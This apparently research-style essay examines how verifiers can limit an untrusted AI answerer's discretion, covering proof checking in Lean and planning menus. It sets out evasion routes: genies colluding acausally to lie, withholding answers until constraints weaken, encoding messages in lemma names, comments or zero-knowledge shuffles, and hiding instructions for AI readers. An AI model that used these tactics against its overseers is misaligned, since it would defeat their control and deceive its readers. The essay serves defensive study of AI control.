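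Yudkowsky objected that the genies could cooperate without any contact, as long as each did better that way. His objection draws on a dispute about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal because it evaluates an action only by what it causes.

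*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) also counts logical consequences. If two programs always give the same output for the same input, choosing one's output also settles the other's. Two copies of one program would then both cooperate, because neither can betray while the other cooperates. *Acausal Trade*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes a broader version in which two agents benefit by each predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they can't communicate.

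The commenter jimrandomh replied that the genies aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. By assumption, each genie cares first about its own release and only then about harming humanity. It would therefore rather have every genie answer honestly than have every genie lie, so it has no reason to cooperate in lying.

Vladimir Nesov thought it was a mistake to treat the genies as separate, and suggested treating all their replies as the result of a single decision. He argued that if the genies value control over the real world at all, they will choose the replies that gain it, and that putting more genies at risk only raises the stakes. jimrandomh answered that Nesov was disputing the assumption about what the genies want, not finding a flaw in the argument based on it. Another commenter, cousin_it, sided with Yudkowsky and compared the problem to scenarios in which a confined AI conspires with others.

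The four-string example suggests that Nesov's objection holds even if we accept the assumption about what the genies want. Steering the user to 110 takes only one lie, and two of the six genies go free, the same number as when all are honest. A genie that chose its policy before knowing which question it would face would have a one-in-three chance of release either way. Even a slight wish to harm the user could then make it prefer 110. The plan for 0010 raises the genie's chance of release to one in two. Only a genie that already knows it is the one to be sacrificed has a reason to back out.

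### Goals limited in time

Christiano did see one way other systems might reward a sacrifice. If refusals helped a future AI system escape, that system might reward the ones that refused. He therefore wanted the genie to care most about whether its reward button or its punishment button gets pressed first. If somebody presses the punishment button first, a later escape can't change that.

The commenter nshepperd suggested that genies that want different things, such as paperclips, staples and spoons, could compromise. They would withhold every proof except one that tricks its readers into releasing a new genie, which would then make some of each. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme if the genies valued the compromise more than their release, and said that time-limited goals would prevent it.

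Such goals do block repayment, but they don't defeat the argument from the four-string example, in which nobody repays anyone and a genie adopts the policy that gives it the best chance before it knows its position. Developers would also have to give an AI system such a goal and ensure it kept the goal as it modified itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was a separate unsolved problem, though Christiano thought it was far easier than giving the system good values.

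### Committing before the facts are known

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Dai developed the idea of choosing a policy in advance. In the paper's example, an agent wants only paperclips. A reliable being says it gave the agent control of the universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. This universe can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, an agent that wants only staples would have had control of a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples.

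The staples agent now asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed that whoever got control would hand it over. For the paperclip agent, this would have replaced a one-in-two chance of 10^10 paperclips with a one-in-two chance of 10^20, which is ten billion times more on average.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers a similar problem, and suggests that someone who doesn't yet know a digit would probably want to write a program that pays a lost bet on it even after seeing proof that it lost. Someone who thinks the digit is equally likely to be even or odd would accept a bet that wins $10,000 if it is even and loses $100 if it is odd. A program that refused to pay after calculating that the digit was odd could not make that bet with anyone able to predict its behaviour.

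In April 2012, Dai asked Christiano whether he still believed in his scheme given this problem. Each genie might commit to cooperating before it had found a proof, when it didn't yet know whether it would win or lose.

Dai doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Even if we should keep a deal we would have made without knowing a digit of pi, it is unclear whether we should keep one we would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. One commenter argued that an agent that knows it has won should keep everything, then changed position several times and ended up confused. The problem therefore doesn't prove that genies would refuse, but Christiano's scheme needs a guarantee that they wouldn't, and nobody could provide one.

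### What Christiano withdrew

Christiano added two notes to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. In the first, he concedes that his argument resembles the causal argument about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second, smaller prize behind. The causal argument favors taking both prizes because your choice can't change what is in the box, but people who leave the smaller prize end up richer. Christiano rejects the causal argument there, so he couldn't rely on the same reasoning about genies. He adds that an AI system might not press its own reward button if it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the real button would be pressed only if the simulated system held back.

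The second note says that the scheme doesn't work at all, and credits Dai and cousin_it. Christiano replied to Dai that he hadn't defined the problem precisely enough, and that his previous article, about keeping an AI system confined, had held up surprisingly well.

He withdrew the claim that rewards and punishments make every "no" honest, and with it the conclusion that the genie has no influence over the answer. The final string is still valid, because the user can run the checker on it. A genie without a proof still can't affect the result. The procedure still finds the first valid answer if every reply is true, so it would work with an answerer that could prove each "no".

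The shorter version with about 80 questions fails too, and a single lie can do more damage there. It uses repeated halving to find how many random constraints a proof can satisfy at once. Suppose the true maximum is 600 out of a possible 1,023, but the first genie falsely says that no proof satisfies 512. The search then ends at 511, which leaves about 2^89 valid proofs instead of one or two. The last genie can return any of these it finds, so this one lie gives it up to 89 bits of discretion. The user could check for this by asking for two different surviving proofs, but another false "no" would hide the problem.

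### Relaxing a constraint after a refusal

Fischer's scheme has a similar weakness. It uses a random hash function with m possible values to remove nearly all valid answers, including, with luck, every dangerous one. If the answerer finds nothing, the verifier may suspect that the constraints were too strict and try again with a smaller m. One commenter suggested starting with a huge m and slowly reducing it until an answer appeared. Fischer warned that this could be very dangerous, because an answerer could withhold answers until the constraints were weak enough to let a dangerous one through.

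If the verifier halves m after every refusal, an answerer can make it nearly certain that a dangerous answer survives by refusing repeatedly. In the earlier example, 2^30 of the 2^60 valid answers are dangerous. With m at 2^40, the chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most one in 1,024. After 20 refusals, m is down to 2^20. About 1,000 dangerous answers then survive on average, and the chance that none does is below one in 1,024.

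The verifier can prevent this by fixing a minimum for m before asking anything. Suppose it draws one list of 58 parity constraints and removes one from the end after each refusal, but never goes below 40. The first 40 constraints then apply at every stage, so a string must meet all of them to pass at any stage. The total risk is therefore at most one in 1,024, however often the answerer refuses. If the verifier drew new constraints at each stage, the risks would add up, but to less than one in 512.

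A hostile answerer can refuse to answer until m reaches the minimum, so the stricter stages give no protection against it. The verifier must therefore choose a minimum that would be safe by itself, and keep to it. Choosing one is hard without a good estimate of how many dangerous answers exist, and a verifier that has waited months for an answer may persuade itself that the original estimate was too cautious.

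Fischer suggests using several different systems, or modifying a system after it fails, and comparing the results. If any system gives a valid answer, then an answer existed, and the systems that failed either withheld it or could not find it. The verifier can replace or retrain those systems. But if every system refuses, the verifier learns nothing from the comparison.

Fischer accepts that answerers could regain the choice by withholding answers if all sufficiently capable systems followed the same rule, such as refusing any question with a certain recognisable feature. Each would have to predict which questions people could answer with the help of other systems, which he considers demanding coordination. A commenter worried that newly trained systems might continue the plan of the ones they replaced, in the hope that whichever finally escaped would reward them all. Christiano hoped to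 rule out this kind of repayment with time-limited goals. Using systems from different companies may not help much if they think alike.

### Making refusal useless

If every "no" must come with a proof, the answerer can't steer the result by refusing. In the four-string example, the genie asked for a string beginning with 10 can't prove that none exists, so it must supply 101 or stop the procedure. The sum-check protocol can provide such proofs, but it needs an answerer with enormous computing power. A less powerful answerer will often be unable to find an answer or prove that none exists, so the verifier will get nothing even if the answerer is honest.

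jsteinhardt suggested asking only questions with unique answers. If 101 were the only valid string, the same false "no" would lead the user to 111, which the checker would reject. The lie could ruin the answer but couldn't replace it with another valid one. He also suggested giving the genies goals that are at odds with each other. Two genies with exactly opposite goals have no plan that benefits both. But with three or more genies, two may still gain by working together against a third.

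Knowing only that a question has an answer helps less. If the answerer gives none, the verifier can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling to find one. The verifier can learn more by mixing in questions it has already solved. For example, it could multiply pairs of large primes and ask for the factors of these products, mixed with similar numbers it can't factor itself. If the answerer factors hundreds of these numbers and then fails on one of the same kind, it may be withholding the answer. This works only if the answerer can't tell which questions are tests, so it doesn't work for a famous unsolved conjecture, because nobody can prepare a test with a known answer that looks just like one.

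The simplest remedy is for the verifier to drop a question after one refusal and accept that it will go unanswered. The answerer then can't get a different answer or weaker constraints by refusing, but it can still decide which projects succeed. If ten rival companies each submit a design problem that the answerer can solve, it can choose which of them to help in 1,024 ways, which gives it 10 bits of discretion.

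The verifier could reduce the answerer's choice to one bit by releasing all ten answers together or none. But then one honest failure would block the other nine answers. If an honest answerer solves each problem 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten companies would get their designs only about 35 per cent of the time.

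## What verified answers can do to the people who read them

When an answerer hands over an answer, people usually read it and see much more than the checker tested. Mathematical proofs are a good example because computers can check them strictly.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Users mostly write tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to look for the next steps. Lean expands these into a long, low-level proof that Polu, Han and Sutskever compare to assembly code. A program called the kernel then checks every step. According to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the kernel has only a couple of thousand lines of code, and bugs in the software that found the proof can't make it accept a false theorem.

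The kernel doesn't check anything that authors write for human readers. Lean discards comments before the kernel runs. A lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one, can have any name not already used in the file. Lemmas can come in any order, as long as each comes before those that use it. If an answerer picks 100 names from a list of 1,024 words, the names alone give it nearly 1,000 bits of discretion, enough for a message of about 200 letters.

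Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches its English title. The lecture gives an example named "primes_are_odd", which a reader would take to mean that every prime above 2 is odd. The formal statement is that if a prime number equals 4, it is odd. No prime equals 4, so the statement is true but empty, and Lean accepts it. Lean's mathematical library defines x/0 and log 0 as 0, so a theorem about division may cover cases that readers would assume it excludes.

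Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on. This exposes a proof that assumes its conclusion as an extra axiom, but not an impossible condition inside the theorem. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check AI-written proofs against them. If the verifier writes those statements before consulting the answerer, people need to understand only the statements and the definitions used in them.

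### Two proofs of one theorem

Even when a statement is correct, the choice of proof affects what a reader learns. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with the theorem that if a matrix A is symmetric, the trace of A² (A multiplied by itself) is never negative. A symmetric matrix is a square grid of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the main diagonal.

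Let A have rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Then A² has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its trace is 10. Here are two ways to see why it couldn't be negative:

1. The trace of A² is the sum, over every position in A, of the number there times the number in the mirror-image position. In a symmetric matrix those two numbers are equal, so every product is a square. Here the sum is 1² + 2² + 2² + 1² = 10.
2. A symmetric matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. This one stretches by a factor of 3 in one direction and −1 (a flip) in the other. A² applies each stretch twice, and the trace is the sum of the stretch factors, so it is 3² + (−1)² = 10.

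The first proof shows where symmetry matters. For the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the mirror-image numbers have opposite signs, and the trace of its square is −2. The second proof also gives the trace of all the other powers of A. For example, the trace of A³ is 3³ + (−1)³ = 26. Someone who read only the first proof would be just as sure of the theorem but might never think about stretches. An answerer can therefore influence what its readers try next by choosing which proof to give, without hiding any message in it.

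### When the paper and the code differ

Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the second proof in Lean, but it returned the first. They also gave it an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. That proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT's Lean version used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

This happens because an AI system can keep revising the formal proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check whether the reasoning matches the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by changing the reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop, so no program can do it reliably for every text.

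They found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. The company published a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five. A bound on the effects of pressure has a different formula and derivation in Lean.

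Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not necessarily the argument that people read. A hostile answerer could use the paper to tell readers anything it wanted them to believe, because Lean wouldn't test what the paper says.

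### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results, and a family can include alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

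A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument, which also invalidated a construction that two of them used. It revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs Lean hasn't checked.

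Mathematicians disagree about how useful the manuscripts are. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But according to *« De la pure folie »* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford counts dozens of remarkable results. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era.

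A Lean proof doesn't make a result easier to read. Epoch AI describes an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. If one line in a thousand involved a free yes-or-no choice, the file would leave the answerer 1,200 bits of discretion.

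The model may also have chosen some of the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, and suggested that the model had proposed them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model had some control over what to prove as well as how to prove it, and a proof checker can't limit that.

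Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, because he thinks open science requires it. The list could also help people look for withheld answers, for example by showing where the model failed on problems easier than others it solved.

### Could a proof carry a threat?

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano worried that a correct proof could hide "an encoding of some terrible threat". He wrote that if the genie is smart enough, you should be "really, really scared of letting it say anything at all".

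He is clearly right that a valid proof can carry a message, since names and comments alone leave plenty of room for one. Whether the message could change what a mathematician does is a question about people, which can't be settled by checking the proof. Experiments on how well AI systems persuade people in conversation are only indirect evidence, because a system in conversation can respond to each doubt as it comes up, while a proof is fixed and its readers are looking for mistakes. But someone who knows that Lean has checked a theorem may trust the text around it more than they should.

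Complaints about the October manuscripts concern errors, credit and bad writing, not hidden messages. Text that readers want to delete is unlikely to persuade them of much. But these complaints are weak evidence about a system that is trying to influence its readers, because it would have a reason to write well.

Ordinary kinds of influence seem more likely than an encoded threat. A paper can exaggerate its importance, leave out other people's work or direct readers towards a particular next problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's first press release about an earlier set of results seemed to overlook recent human progress on one of the problems. That press release came from the company, but a paper written by a model could leave out the same facts and still have a valid Lean proof.

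The reader may also be another AI system. The mathematician in Information Age asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and the reply described it as a serious hallucination. Bastounis and colleagues used ChatGPT to look for differences between OpenAI's paper and the Lean code. Comments or lemma names that mean nothing to a person could contain instructions for such a model, especially if the answerer came from the same company and could predict how the model would respond.

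### Ways to remove the message

The safest remedy is to keep only the theorem. If the user writes the formal statement in advance, a trusted program can check the proof in Lean, delete the proof and report only whether it passed, as with the one-bit provability oracle. This loses little for an engineer who only needs to know that a circuit design is correct, but it deprives a mathematician of the whole argument.

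In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders therefore had no explanation of the result and only OpenAI's word that it was true. A trusted Lean check could give them another reason to believe the result, but it wouldn't explain it.

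A less drastic remedy is to strip the proof with a trusted program that deletes the comments, replaces the lemma names with numbers, removes unused lemmas and sorts the rest by a fixed rule. The kernel would check the result again, so a bug in the program couldn't make a false theorem pass. Stripping takes little compute and would erase the 200-letter message in the names, but it would also remove names and comments that help honest readers follow the argument. It would leave the mathematical choices in place, so the two proofs about the trace would still be different.

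Rewriting the proof can remove more of these choices. Suppose a trusted program keeps only the statements of the lemmas and finds its own proof of each one. The answerer then controls only which lemmas appear. If 20 are enough, people can inspect 20 statements instead of a million lines of code. Using fewer lemmas leaves larger gaps between them, so the trusted program has to be more capable, and a program that could prove the result without any lemmas wouldn't need the answerer.

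A language model could do the rewriting, but it would be another untrusted author. Translating the Lean proof back into English has the same problem because, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, somebody must check that the translation is faithful. Shortening a proof can also make it harder to understand, since the shortest proof may leave out the step that explains why the theorem is true.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

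A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose an answerer knows how to match the parts of two wiring diagrams and wants to prove that a matching exists without showing it:

1. The answerer shuffles the labels of the first diagram and sends the shuffled version.
2. The verifier flips a coin and asks how the shuffled diagram matches either the first or the second original.
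3. The answerer sends that matching, and the verifier checks it.

If the two originals don't match, the answerer can meet at most one of the two possible requests, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. If they do match, an honest answerer reveals only random shuffles. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, similar protocols work for any claim with a short proof, including the claim that a theorem has a Lean proof below a certain length.

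However, zero-knowledge proofs protect the answerer's secret, not the reader. A dishonest answerer can hide a message by choosing its shuffles instead of drawing them at random. With ten parts, each shuffle has 3,628,800 options, so 20 rounds could carry about 436 bits. To block this, a trusted program must handle the messages and release only the verdict. The user then gets a single bit, just as if the program had checked an ordinary proof and deleted it, but the zero-knowledge proof usually takes much more computation. It makes sense mainly when the answerer's owner wants to keep the proof secret, or when the verifier shouldn't hold a copy that somebody might later read.

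### What readers would lose

Many mathematicians care more about why a theorem is true than whether it is. The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems, but that solutions are only a proxy for new understanding. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports a similar complaint that mathematicians may be unable to build on results if they don't know how the model reached them. On this view, any remedy that hides the proof removes most of the proof's value.

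*OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted said the October release only began the process, because people still need time to understand the work. They could gain that understanding without reading the model's own text. A verifier could first release only the fact that a theorem is true, so that mathematicians know a proof is worth looking for. If they get stuck, it could release the stripped statement of one lemma, then another, until they can finish the proof themselves. Each lemma would give the answerer some influence over their thinking, but far less than a finished paper would. However, mathematicians would spend time finding arguments that the answerer had already written down.

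## What canonical answers cost in design and planning

Two plans that pass the same check can differ greatly in how well they work, whereas a theorem is equally true whichever valid proof the answerer picks. In planning, a rule that removes the answerer's choice may therefore produce a worse plan.

### Three clinics

Suppose a council wants to build three clinics in a district with three valleys, and an AI adviser offers to choose the sites. The council's specification requires everyone to live within a two-hour walk of a clinic, which here takes one clinic per valley. A short program can check this on a map. Each valley has three possible sites, so there are 27 valid plans, which gives the adviser about 4.8 bits of discretion.

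| Valley | Site | Average walk (minutes) | What the specification omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | 50 | The road floods for three months a year |
| North | B | 40 | Nothing important |
| North | C | 45 | The adviser's maker owns the land |
| Middle | D | 40 | Nothing important |
| Middle | E | 30 | Half the valley avoids this village because of a feud |
| Middle | F | 45 | The adviser's maker owns the land |
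| South | G | 45 | Nurses can't find housing nearby |
| South | H | 35 | Nothing important |
| South | I | 40 | The adviser's maker owns the land |

The adviser knows everything in the last column, and the council as a body knows none of it. If the valleys have equal populations, these are the results of five ways to choose:

| Method | Plan | Average walk (minutes) | Problems outside the specification |
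|---|---|---|---|
| First in dictionary order | ADG | 45 | Flooded road, no nurses |
| Drawing lots | Any of the 27 | 41 on average | On average, one site with a practical fault and one on the maker's land |
| Shortest average walk | BEH | 35 | The feud |
| Free choice by a well-meaning adviser | BDH | 38 | None |
| Free choice by a self-interested adviser | CFI | 43 | Every clinic is on the maker's land |

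Dictionary order gives ADG whether or not the adviser knows about the flooding. Drawing lots gives the best plan, BDH, one time in 27. The secondary objective, the shortest walk, does better because it uses a fact the council thought to measure, but it also leaves out what only the adviser knows.

Ethiopia faces a much larger version of this problem. Its Ministry of Health is upgrading basic health posts to offer services such as childbirth care, but can't afford to upgrade them all. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains that planners can calculate how many people a set of sites would serve, but that expert judgement and negotiation still dominate the final decisions. Experts' knowledge of terrain and local politics, for example, is hard to express as a formula.

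### Good judgement and bad aims

The council would like the plan to depend on what the adviser knows but not on what it wants, but the checker tests only the plan, not the adviser's reasons for choosing it. If the adviser is free to avoid site E because of the feud, it is also free to choose site F because of who owns the land. If it had to choose between two plans drawn at random, a self-interested adviser would get its favourite plan only 2 times in 27, but a well-meaning adviser would get the best plan just as rarely. On this argument, the loss is inherent, because the freedom that lets the adviser use good judgement also lets it pursue bad aims.

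The argument assumes that the adviser can't state its reasons in a form the council can check. If the adviser says the road to site A floods, the council can ask the people who live there and add a condition about roads. The loss is unavoidable only for judgement that the adviser can't put into words or that nobody else can test, such as a sense that one village will look after its clinic better than another.

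A defender of fixed rules can also reply that the council should remove the adviser's freedom only over choices the council does not care about. It might not care about the order of the rooms or the colour of the doors, so a rule could settle both without making the design worse for the council, and stop the adviser from hiding a message in them.

People can be indifferent out of ignorance. Before hearing about the flood, the council might have been happy with either A or B. A rule is harmless only if nothing the council could later learn would make it care about the choice.

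### Plans that cost almost the same

Planners have studied the gap between a model's best plan and the plan people prefer for decades. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), Brill, Chang and Hopkins observed that many plans can score almost equally well on the issues in a model and still be drastically different. Some of them may be much better on issues the model leaves out. The method in the title, usually shortened to MGA, works like this:

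1. Find the lowest possible cost.
2. Set a limit slightly above it, such as 2 per cent more.
3. Within that limit, search for plans that differ as much as possible from those already found.

DeCarolis (2011) brought the method to energy planning in *Using modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) to expand our thinking*, and later studies in that field found a very wide range of choice. Neumann and Brown (2019) modelled a European electricity system with no carbon emissions in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*. The cheapest design costs €246 billion a year and gets about 79 per cent of its electricity from wind.

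Planners could add or remove roughly 200 gigawatts of onshore wind by spending 0.5 per cent more than the lowest-cost design requires, or about €1.2 billion more a year. They could do without onshore wind for 4 per cent more, about €10 billion, without offshore wind for 7.5 per cent more, and without solar for 10 per cent more. But every design within 10 per cent of the lowest cost needs either onshore or offshore wind, along with some hydrogen storage and some new transmission capacity.

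In *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality*, Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022) modelled all of Europe's energy use, not just electricity. They produced 441 workable designs within 10 per cent of the lowest cost. Reliance on biofuels or batteries ranged from none to essential, according to their summary (*diversity of options*, 2022).

Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues compared six such studies in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (2025). If costs could rise 2 per cent above the minimum, wind capacity could change by up to 47 per cent of the cheapest design's total renewable capacity, and solar by up to 68 per cent.

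A rule that always selects the cheapest design would discard all these alternatives for a saving that may not be real. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), which applies MGA to power grids, notes that such plans can differ in cost by much less than the uncertainty in the problem itself. But this range of costs is also approximation slack, which a hostile solver could exploit.

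### Do planners want alternatives?

There is some evidence that they do. Lombardi and colleagues cite research on the history of Britain's energy system, which found that real decisions departed substantially from the cheapest path, mainly because decision-makers valued particular features more than the savings. In *MGA*, Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990) present experimental evidence that people working with a computer make better decisions when they see a few different options than when they see a set of similar ones.

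The British history shows that people wanted something the models left out, but it doesn't show that they chose well. Lobbying could also have moved the system away from the cheapest path. Most energy studies still present a single cheapest plan for each scenario. Lombardi and colleagues attribute this partly to heavy computing demands and partly to users who want simple results.

### Choosing from a menu

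One compromise is to let a person choose from a menu of valid plans. If the adviser writes the menu, the adviser can include its maker's land in every plan, so a trusted program should write the menu by a fixed rule. For example, for each of the nine clinic sites, the program could find the valid plan that includes that site and has the shortest average walk. This gives seven different plans: BEH, and six that each replace one of its sites.

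BDH is one of the seven, so a councillor who has heard about the feud can choose it. The council then has 2.8 bits of choice, and the adviser has none unless the council asks it for a recommendation. The average walk is about three minutes longer under BDH than under BEH. But if site H also had a hidden problem, no plan on the menu would avoid both bad sites, because each changes only one site of BEH.

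People choosing from the menu also bring only their own knowledge to it. Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981), in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, argue that people can apply knowledge they left out of a model only when the options they see differ in ways they know about. They add that an analyst can cope with only a few options.

AI researchers have run into the same problem in programs that plan sequences of actions. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) describes top-k planning, which finds the k lowest-cost plans. These can be nearly identical. If builders can do five tasks in any order at the same cost, there are 120 plans for a single clinic design, and the ten lowest-cost plans may all be for that design.

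Diverse planning looks for plans that differ in more important ways, though somebody still has to define which differences count. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) describes an approach by Vadlamudi and Kambhampati that generates many plans within a cost limit, then extracts a varied subset.

In energy planning, that person is usually the modeller. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) points out that modellers typically apply MGA without explicit input from the people affected, so the modellers' decisions determine how the options vary. Modellers can also miss options by accident. *ORACLE* (2025) tested existing MGA methods on a model of Switzerland's energy system and found that the methods left significant parts of the near-optimal range unexplored.

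Large menus take a lot of computing. Neumann and Brown produced 384 designs in their main analysis, at an average of 6.5 hours each. The total was about 2,500 hours of computing, though they ran many at once. Lombardi (2022) notes that the number of possible alternatives is virtually infinite, so even this covers only a small part of the range. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University sort similar designs into groups and show one from each, but warn that the groups will be biased if the search was not thorough.

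### Fixed rules for the details

Another compromise is to let people or an adviser make the main decisions and leave the rest to a canonical rule. Trabelsi and colleagues designed a system for Ethiopia that works roughly this way. A language model uses expert advice to set how many facilities each district gets. An ordinary program then places the facilities one at a time, each in the map square that brings the most additional people within reach.

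Suppose there are ten facilities to place in five districts of 1,000 squares each. If the language model chose all ten squares freely, it would have about 101 bits of discretion. It has only about 10 bits if it chooses how many facilities each district gets and the program picks the squares, breaking ties by a fixed rule. The program needs little computing because it doesn't try to prove that its locations are the best possible.

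The system can also limit how much coverage is lost by following the advice. Two settings, each between 0 and 1, control this limit. α sets how many choices the program protects, and β sets how close the gain from those choices must be to the best available. The final plan always reaches at least 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible coverage. With both settings at 1, the guarantee is 63 per cent, and the program effectively ignores the advice. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, the guarantee is 39 per cent, and with α at 0 there is none.

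In tests on three regions, coverage fell as the plans followed the advice more closely. Google's Gemini wrote both the advice and the formula that scored how well a plan followed it. The tests therefore show how the trade-off works, but not whether real experts' knowledge would be worth the lost coverage.

Using a fixed rule for details also requires knowing which details don't matter. Suppose a rule puts the steps for opening a clinic in alphabetical order unless the specification forbids it. "Deliver vaccines" would come before "install refrigerator", and the vaccines would spoil. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) proposes a middle ground between treating every order of the same steps as a different plan and treating all orders as the same plan. Only the orders that matter count as different, but somebody must identify which ones those are.

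### Revising the specification

The council could instead apply a fixed rule, reject the result if it sees a problem, and add a condition that rules the problem out. Dictionary order gives ADG first. When a resident explains that the road to A floods, the council requires roads that stay open all year, which rules out nine plans. The rule then gives BDG. When the health service says it can't house nurses at G, the council adds a condition about housing and gets BDH. If the rule had started with the shortest walk, the council would have had to reject only BEH.

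This also lets the council use the adviser's knowledge at less risk. Suppose the adviser may only report facts, and the council checks each one before adding a condition. The adviser can still choose whether to mention the flood, the feud and the housing shortage. Under dictionary order, those choices can lead only to ADG, BDG, ADH or BDH, none of which uses land owned by the adviser's maker. The adviser therefore has two bits of discretion instead of 4.8.

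Whoever can reject plans has most of the remaining choice. An official who needs no reason could reject 26 plans in a row to reach CFI, the last in dictionary order. Having to give a true reason that applies to every plan would make this much harder, because the official would need a separate objection to each of the six sites that the adviser's maker doesn't own, or one broad enough to cover several.

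Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), gave a reason to expect many rounds of revision. They argued that social policy problems have no definitive formulation, because people discover what the problem is by considering ways to solve it. Someone who sets out to reduce poverty must decide whether the cause is a weak economy, poor education or something else, and each diagnosis suggests a remedy. Similarly, a council that studies clinic sites may find that its residents most need a bus.

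If Rittel and Webber are right, no council can write a complete specification before it sees any plans. Revision also has no natural stopping point, and they observed that planners usually stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Their argument is less convincing for technical parts of a plan, such as the voltage of a refrigerator, which engineers can specify once and for all.

Rittel and Webber also warned that planners can't experiment freely, because every attempt has lasting consequences. The council can reject a plan on paper after a meeting and perhaps a survey, but rejecting a finished clinic wastes the money spent building it. Trabelsi and colleagues allow for budgets that arrive yearly, with each round adding to the facilities already chosen. Building one clinic a year would let the council learn from the first before choosing the second, but people in the last valley would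 wait two more years for theirs.
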